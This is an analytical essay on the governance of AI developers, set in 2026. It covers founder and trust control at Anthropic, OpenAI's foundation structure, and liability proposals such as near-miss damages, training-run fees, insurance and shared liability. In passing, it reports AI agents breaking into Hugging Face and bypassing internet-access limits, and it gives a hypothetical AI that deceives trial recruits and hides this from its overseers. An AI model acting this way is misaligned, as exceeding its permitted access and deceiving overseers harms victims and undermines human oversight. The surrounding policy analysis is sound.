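Founder control ends if the number of founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. The trust's share never expires, and its trustees, who choose their own successors, would then be the most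 powerful group at the company.

The founders hold a much smaller share of Anthropic's equity than of its votes. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders, including some options and unvested awards. That was roughly an eighth of the company at the time of its listing. If a delay cost shareholders $100 billion, the founders would lose about $13 billion. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of those shares. A founder who wants to protect outsiders can therefore do so largely at other investors' expense, although she may regret the money her charities lose.

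The same gap could make a founder less careful. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. The argument from future profits assumes that the people in charge lose a fortune if the company fails. A founder who had given away nearly all her shares would lose little, so she would have to be careful out of conscience instead.

### OpenAI's foundation

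A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, which has no founders' share of this kind. Under an agreement that OpenAI reached in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a public benefit corporation runs the business, and the foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The foundation owned about 26% of the corporation when the agreement took effect, so its power comes from its special rights rather than majority ownership.

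Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. Delaware's attorney general described a stricter rule for OpenAI, whose directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model. On paper, this removes profit as a consideration in the decisions most relevant to catastrophic harm.

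The people who apply the rule may still care about profit. At the outset, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. Regulators could also relax the terms. One observer told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

### What the companies did in 2026

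Both companies paused some training in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training again because an agent had bypassed limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. That month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

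These decisions probably had a commercial downside. According to thezvi, Anthropic had regained the lead and would keep it at least until OpenAI's next release. But a company that cared only about profit might have held back too, because a model that ignores its limits can attack a customer, and OpenAI had just had to explain one break-in. The pauses lasted weeks and followed failures that had already embarrassed the companies, so they are weak evidence of what either would give up to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet harmed it.

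Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of concern for outsiders. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later named the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

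The refusal may have impressed some customers and employees, but a company seeking only profit would probably have found a compromise before it lost the federal government as a customer and acquired a label that could deter other customers.

In the same month, Anthropic weakened its main promise about slowing down. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the February revision dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

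The same founders ran Anthropic under the same public-benefit charter when it made both decisions. The most likely explanation for the difference is how much the company could lose from each. Refusing one customer's terms loses that customer's business and perhaps some others'. If Anthropic paused while rivals continued, it could lose the race, which the founders may consider bad for the world as well as for the company.

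On 19 November, the day of the listing, Amodei promised more broadly that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times. He added that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve. The money does make a pause easier to afford, although Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for computing power during the pause.

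Amodei's promise does not mention rivals. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, filed less than a month earlier, as making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry, with a single unilateral commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The two statements conflict only if Anthropic has to choose between safety and keeping up with rivals. In that case, no outsider can enforce the promise, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a more specific one.

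### The drift toward profit

A company may gradually stop following its founders' principles, even if the founders are sincere. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in 2017. Suppose a buyer offers to take over a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling to him. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone, but her shares have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is therefore worth only 50 cents to her, so she sells. Directors who expect shareholders to behave this way may start polluting first, to keep the buyer away.

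Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could prevent this with protective charter clauses, shares with extra votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. AI companies adopted versions of all three. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that the companies were guarding against the wrong people. In its account, the main threat comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot replace.

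Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. No shareholder could vote the directors out. But OpenAI's employees held equity that investors were preparing to buy, and the share price had nearly tripled since the year before. After the dismissal, some of those investors withdrew and considered valuing the equity at zero. Employees threatened to resign en masse.

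Microsoft made the threat credible by offering all of them jobs. It had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied the company's computing power. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. He was chief executive again within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

The article presents its account of motives as partly speculation. Employees may have trusted Altman or resented a decision that the board barely explained. Whatever their reasons, the episode showed that a board can have full legal control and still lose if the staff and the main supplier refuse to work with it.

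TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic told its investors at the time that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's current structure, strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares. Withholding votes doesn't answer the article, since Microsoft got its way at OpenAI without a vote on the board.

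Depending less on others is a better defence. Anthropic buys computing power from several large suppliers, so none could stop its work as easily as Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI's in 2023. Its cash also lets it pay staff without promising them as much of the future profit. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft still run the marketplaces that bring in about 48% of its revenue, and they sell competing models. Employees can also now watch the share price. According to The Tech Portal, they could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year.

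The best answer to the article is that irreplaceable employees can also push a company toward safety. Researchers can threaten to resign over a reckless release, just as they can over a dismissal. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in 2024 after complaining that safety had lost out to new products, and soon joined Anthropic. If a company hires people who share its mission, their power helps protect that mission. Anthropic also gives the most votes on protected matters to employees who have pledged the most stock to charity, who are probably the least likely to put the share price first.

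This answer works better for the founders than for the trust. Anthropic's staff would probably follow the founders in a dispute, as OpenAI's staff followed Altman. If the trust's directors ever dismissed Amodei for being reckless, they might be as helpless as OpenAI's board was.

The Harvard article suggests two ways to keep employees and suppliers from pushing for profit. A company could give its staff more shares if it met safety goals, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. But these awards usually cover three years, and some dangers may take decades to appear. The company could also pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of equity, raising the money with cheap bonds. If it abandoned its mission, the bonds would turn into shares and existing owners would lose part of the company. However, few investors want such bonds, and the owners' loss would depend on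 how many the company had sold, not on how much harm it did to outsiders.

### Permission without a price

As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so directors would satisfy it by counting a tenth of other people's losses, or in practice even a thousandth.

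Nobody outside the company can challenge the balance the directors strike. According to the Harvard article, courts defer to directors who decide carefully and without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the public purpose, so the victims of a release cannot. Similar limits apply to the trust. Anthropic's lawyers say the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. Those shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would have little reason to sue trustees who let a profitable risk go ahead.

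A public-benefit charter permits directors to protect outsiders but doesn't penalize them if they don't. A tax on dangerous releases would affect a selfish founder as much as a kind one. The charter makes a difference only if the people in control already want to use it, and those people will eventually be replaced. Research on foundation-owned companies, most of them European, suggests that a mission lasts longer when the foundation's directors are separate from the managers and think of themselves as owners. The Harvard article cites the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees as a reason to doubt that they will come to think of themselves that way.

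Rivals can also make good intentions ineffective. The patient and concerned controller in the first table would pay $100 billion for a delay that removed a 10% risk. Suppose the delay also lets a less careful company take the lead, raising the risk from that company by 8 percentage points. If she considers a rival's disaster as bad as her own, the delay removes only two points of risk and is worth $24 billion to her, so she won't pay $100 billion for it. Society as a whole would still want the delay, which is worth $166 billion to it. If the rival's risk rose by ten points, even someone who counted every stranger's loss in full would see no reason to wait.

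Anthropic's reported position is that it will slow down if the industry does. A founder who cared deeply about outsiders might choose that position, but so might one who cared only about her shares. The founder who cared about outsiders would welcome a rule requiring every developer to stop at once, while the other would accept it only if it protected her profits.

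## Rules that make the harm payable, and what patience adds to them

A founder who cares only about her shares will still be careful if carelessness costs her money. Lawmakers can ensure that it does, but after a catastrophe the company may owe far more than it can pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect. Several proposals therefore charge the developer for creating the danger, before any catastrophe occurs, or make other people pay what the developer cannot.

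### Damages for near misses

Weil would have courts charge developers for catastrophes that did not happen. If an AI system did limited damage that could easily have been far worse, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, equal to the expected cost of the worse outcome.

Suppose a failure does $100 million of harm, and a jury finds a 1-in-1,000 chance that the same failure would have done $1 trillion. The expected cost of that outcome is $1 billion, so the developer owes $1.1 billion instead of $100 million. A rich developer can pay that from cash, but it could never pay $1 trillion.

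Each failure of this kind does about $1.1 billion of harm on average. Under ordinary damages, a company with $200 billion to lose expects to lose about $300 million per failure, just over a quarter of the harm. Of that, $100 million is for the likely small harm and $200 million is for the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything. The near-miss award raises the expected loss to $1.3 billion, which is slightly too much because the company would also lose its $200 billion in a real catastrophe. Charging only for the $800 billion that it could not pay would correct this by reducing the added damages to $800 million.

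Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds $2 billion, or $20 million per participant. The deception matters because a system that behaved this way might have hidden its aims until it could do much more damage.

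American law makes such awards difficult. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $1 billion award is ten times the compensation, and the drug-trial award is 200 times. In 1993 the Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim much more. But it explained in 2007 that this reasoning covers only potential harm to the person who sued, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the case. State courts or legislatures could not override the constitutional limit, though Weil thinks they could drop the malice requirement.

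### What a near miss can reveal

Critics doubt that a court could tell a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1-in-100,000 chance, a difference that would cut the added damages from $1 billion to $10 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to vary widely and leave out much of the available information. Developers might then decide that it is safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards.

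Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, even if it is unstated. A regulator must make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how a particular system failed and heard experts from both sides. Variation between juries also does less damage than it seems to, because companies base their safety spending on the average award they expect. A consistent bias would be worse, for instance if juries ignored any disaster that sounded like science fiction.

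Weil concedes that near-miss damages work poorly if small failures rarely come before large ones. They also work poorly if the cheapest ways to prevent small failures leave the large danger in place. Suppose the company with $200 billion finds the fault before release and can fix it in two ways. Retraining the model costs $500 million and removes the fault. A filter costs $50 million and blocks the behaviour that would usually expose the fault, but leaves the 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe:

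| Choice | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Add the filter | $250 million | $1.05 billion |
| Retrain the model | $500 million | $500 million |

The company adds the filter and removes the warning sign but leaves nearly all of the danger. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this pattern, but nobody has much evidence either way.

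Legislatures could make the filter less attractive. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests extra damages against developers that injure someone after failing to look for such harms or to hire independent investigators. An investigator with access to the model might find the fault behind the filter.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also describes dangers that lawsuits could not address. A developer might publish technical details that help slower rivals catch up, which pushes the leaders to hurry and take less care. If one of the leaders then caused a disaster, a court could not reasonably hold the first developer responsible. Strict rules in one country might also drive developers abroad, where that country's courts would struggle to collect damages.

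### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to buy coverage from the government, paying a fee for each training run. The government would then take on the liability for certain disasters. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion.

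A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the odds in a regular survey. The experts would include the developers, who know most about their own models but save money by calling them safe. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of scoring surveys. Each expert gives her own answer and predicts how often the others will give each possible answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than the group predicted.

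Suppose 30% of the experts answer "1 in 10,000" when the group had predicted 20%. Each of them scores the logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.4. If 40% answer "1 in a million" when the group had predicted 55%, each of them scores about −0.3. The method assumes that people who sincerely hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do. An honest answer then gives the best expected score, as long as most other people are honest too.

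A developer facing a $1 billion fee might give up a small survey payment to lie. Trout suggests much larger payments, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The developer would then gain nothing by understating its own danger, though it might still exaggerate its rivals' danger to raise their fees. Independent experts would therefore have to make up most of the group, and the government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

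The fees would help pay for safety research, which developers underfund because rivals can copy the results. Weil agrees that liability alone would not solve this problem. Under the matching formula that Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the government raises the total to $16 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing, because no other developer has shown that it finds the project useful.

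The main weakness is that the fee still depends on a guess about the probability of extinction, however carefully that guess is collected. If an extinction would destroy $3,400 trillion worth of American lives, as in the earlier example, a 1-in-100,000 chance justifies a fee of $34 billion, while a 1-in-10-million chance justifies only $340 million. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power. Unless the government adjusted the fee for each developer's precautions, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one that trained a model of the same size.

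Trout acknowledges that the government could not pay for an extinction either. But unlike damages, a fee charged in advance would still discourage a dangerous training run, because the developer would pay it while courts and banks still worked.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead. An insurer would judge the danger before release, and the developer would start paying for the risk immediately.

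*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring only the leading developers to insure, and only against catastrophes, with at least $2 billion of cover. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and a developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Conversations with insurers suggested that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but probably not much more than $500 million. The government might therefore have to encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or force insurers to offer the cover jointly.

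Even $2 billion would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster, so the main benefit would come from an insurer that inspects its customers. Whether insurance makes those customers careless depends on what the insurer does. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets premiums partly according to what it finds. The US fund for oil spills gets its money mainly from a fixed tax on each barrel. Careful and careless oil companies pay the same rate, so the fund compensates victims without rewarding care.

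Insurers can also reduce their losses by helping customers win lawsuits rather than prevent accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see evidence of this in cyber insurance, where companies conceal investigation findings that might prove negligence. Rules requiring companies to disclose serious incidents would make such concealment harder.

### Making rivals pay

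American nuclear operators already share the cost of one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of coverage. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, and all operators together pay the next $13 billion or so. The third layer is the government, because the Act caps operators' liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

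Trout and colleagues credit the Act with giving insurers the confidence to cover nuclear power, and they think a similar structure could work for AI. Weil opposes copying it because, he argues, regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Under the Act's liability limits, AI developers and their insurers would pay about 1.4% of a $1 trillion disaster.

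The Act's fees for government cover also did little to encourage safety. Trout explains that they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

Friedman proposes making other leading AI developers pay the damages that a bankrupt developer cannot. Suppose a developer with $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. The others would owe the remaining $800 billion, divided according to how risky each was, so a developer that accounted for 30% of their combined risk would owe $240 billion. A formula would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power and revenue from AI, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits sets banks' contributions.

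Companies facing bills of that size would have a strong reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer that charges careful members less. Many of the largest American law firms already insure one another this way, although they compete for clients. Lawmakers might have to exempt these agreements from competition law.

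The company that caused the disaster would still lose only what it had, so any extra pressure on it would have to come from its rivals. Friedman responds to the worry that companies will take less care if rivals pay by saying that the rivals would contribute only after the responsible company had run out of money. The public already bears the losses that the company can't cover. He would consider rescuing a company earlier, perhaps with a loan, if its collapse would interrupt important safety work.

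Sharing liability would raise the limit on what the industry could lose but would not remove it. Alphabet or Microsoft might survive a $240 billion bill, but a smaller developer probably would not, and a $16 trillion pandemic could bankrupt them all. The rule would also achieve little if courts rarely held the first company liable.

### Making shareholders pay

Lawmakers could also raise the ceiling by weakening limited liability. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not fully compensate the people it had injured, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their shares.

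Suppose the developer with $200 billion in assets had a market value of $1.5 trillion before it caused $1 trillion of damage. Someone with $1,000 of its shares would lose them and owe another $533. A fund with 5% of the company would owe $40 billion. Because investors would pay less for shares in a dangerous developer, that developer would find it harder to raise money, and nobody would have to calculate a fee in advance.

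The rule has a precedent in banking. Until the 1930s, shareholders in failed American national banks could owe an extra amount, up to the face value of their shares. But that liability was capped, and bank shareholders were easier to find than the millions of people and funds that own shares in a large company today.

Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, objected in 1992 that shares would end up with investors courts could not collect from, such as foreign funds or shell companies with no other assets. Shareholders might also sell as soon as they suspected trouble. Even honest shareholders could not cover the largest disasters. After a $16 trillion pandemic, the person with $1,000 of shares would owe more than $10,000.

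### Negligence and regulation

These proposals all need someone to put a price on dangers that nobody can measure well. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues for relying mainly on regulation. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, would fill the gap until regulation exists and support it afterwards.

Victims may not know whom to sue. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous, and a lawsuit can take decades. But tort law already applies to AI developers, and courts usually treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that ignored a regulator's safety rules would therefore risk damages as well as a fine.

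In his later article, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence gives companies that could not pay for the whole harm more reason to take care, as in Shavell's model. He adds that AI models can benefit people who never pay for them. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it may help defenders even more. Strict liability would make its developer pay for the attacks without rewarding it for the protection. Weil answers that governments should subsidize those benefits directly instead of excusing the harm.

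They also disagree about whether releasing a model can be negligent if no precaution could have made it safe. Weil thinks it cannot, because courts ask which precaution was missing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treated AI models the same way, a developer would have to consider whether to release a model at all, as well as how to release it carefully.

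Ramakrishnan also identifies two ways any liability can backfire. Testing produces evidence that victims can use in court, so a developer may prefer not to look for dangers. A developer that expects to go bankrupt also has little to lose by taking more risk. If it has $200 billion and expects to owe $300 billion, its owners' only hope of keeping anything is a reckless release with a 10% chance of earning $200 billion.

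For these reasons, Ramakrishnan wants laws that require developers to investigate risks and give independent inspectors the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he now says highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

Shavell offered a general way to choose between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared them on four points:

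- **Knowledge.** Liability works better if companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of reducing them.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if the harm could exceed what a company owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation works better if companies will often escape being sued, for instance because the harm is widespread or hard to trace.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators have to supervise everyone.

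When a model deletes a customer's files, most of these points favour liability, because the developer knows its product, can pay for the damage and will probably hear from the customer's lawyers. For a pandemic, the developer's inability to pay strongly favours regulation, even though the developer knows far more than the regulator. Shavell's related model of the same year supports using both. Regulation sets a minimum standard, and liability gives companies that can pay a reason to exceed it.

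Weil's main objection to relying on regulation is that it works best for precautions experts already understand. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI reliably safe, and a developer that follows every rule has no further reason to find out unless it must also pay for the remaining risk.

### The law as it stands

Ramakrishnan describes ordinary tort law as the only legal institution that governs AI development in the United States in any general way. Its first major tests involve individual harms, not catastrophes. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions.

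A federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot made by Character Technologies was a product, a classification that can expose a developer to stricter liability than negligence. Courts have disagreed about whether other software counts as a product. Even if AI models count as products, product liability applies only to those a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a stolen model or one that escaped during internal testing, though negligence law could.

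California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse and serious crimes by their own models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 Mondaq article. Regulators can enforce these duties, but the laws do not make developers pay for the expected harm. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the added damages in the near-miss example.

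Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers disclosed enough about their models.

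The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and lost data without proving negligence. But the directive compensates them only for harm that has happened, so companies owe nothing under it for a near miss.

### What patience adds once there is a bill

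The case for longer horizons is strongest where the law makes a company pay but the payment is years away. Suppose a company expects to owe $10 billion in 15 years. At a discount rate of 10%, that bill is worth about $2.4 billion today. At 3%, it is worth about $6.4 billion. If a $4 billion precaution would prevent the harm and the bill, only the more patient owners, who discount at 3%, would pay for it.

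Now suppose that weaker law would make the company pay only $1 billion for the same harm:

| Bill in 15 years | Worth today at 10% | Worth today at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, under weaker law | $0.24 billion | $0.64 billion |
| $10 billion, under stronger law | $2.4 billion | $6.4 billion |

Patience adds $0.4 billion to the loss that owners count under the weaker law and $4 billion under the stronger one. It would add nothing if the law imposed no liability. The legal reform alone makes the counted loss ten times larger, patience alone makes it about 2.7 times larger, and together they make it about 27 times larger.

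Patience lets lawmakers deter more harm with penalties that they can collect. They could try to make up for impatience with a larger penalty, but it would have to be about $27 billion to worry owners who discount at 10% as much as a $10 billion penalty worries the patient owners. The company might not be able to pay that much, and courts might consider it excessive.

Charging earlier is an alternative to making owners patient. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that premiums bring distant costs forward for managers who expect to leave within a few years. If the company paid about $500 million a year into an account earning 4%, it would have the $10 billion after 15 years. Owners who discount at 10% would value those payments at $3.8 billion today, and owners who discount at 3% at $6 billion, a much smaller gap than for a single payment at the end.

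A fee that the developer pays before training would affect patient and impatient owners equally, but the government would have to set it when it knew least about the danger. A jury or regulator that waited could study how the system had behaved. If owners are patient, lawmakers can wait for that evidence without losing most of the deterrent.

Some remedies meant to lengthen horizons would also make damages easier to collect. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, a minimum holding period would stop shareholders from selling at the first sign of trouble. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making directors and executives personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not employed independent investigators. Deferring their pay would keep some of their money available until damages were due.

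Longer horizons would have to come with inspections, because owners who care about a distant bill also have more reason to hide evidence, as DuPont's case showed. Inspections would also help with impatience. An executive whose shares vest over five years may not care about a bill due in fifteen, but she cares what buyers will pay for her shares. If inspectors published their findings, buyers could take the future bill into account, and she would bear part of it through a lower price when she sold.
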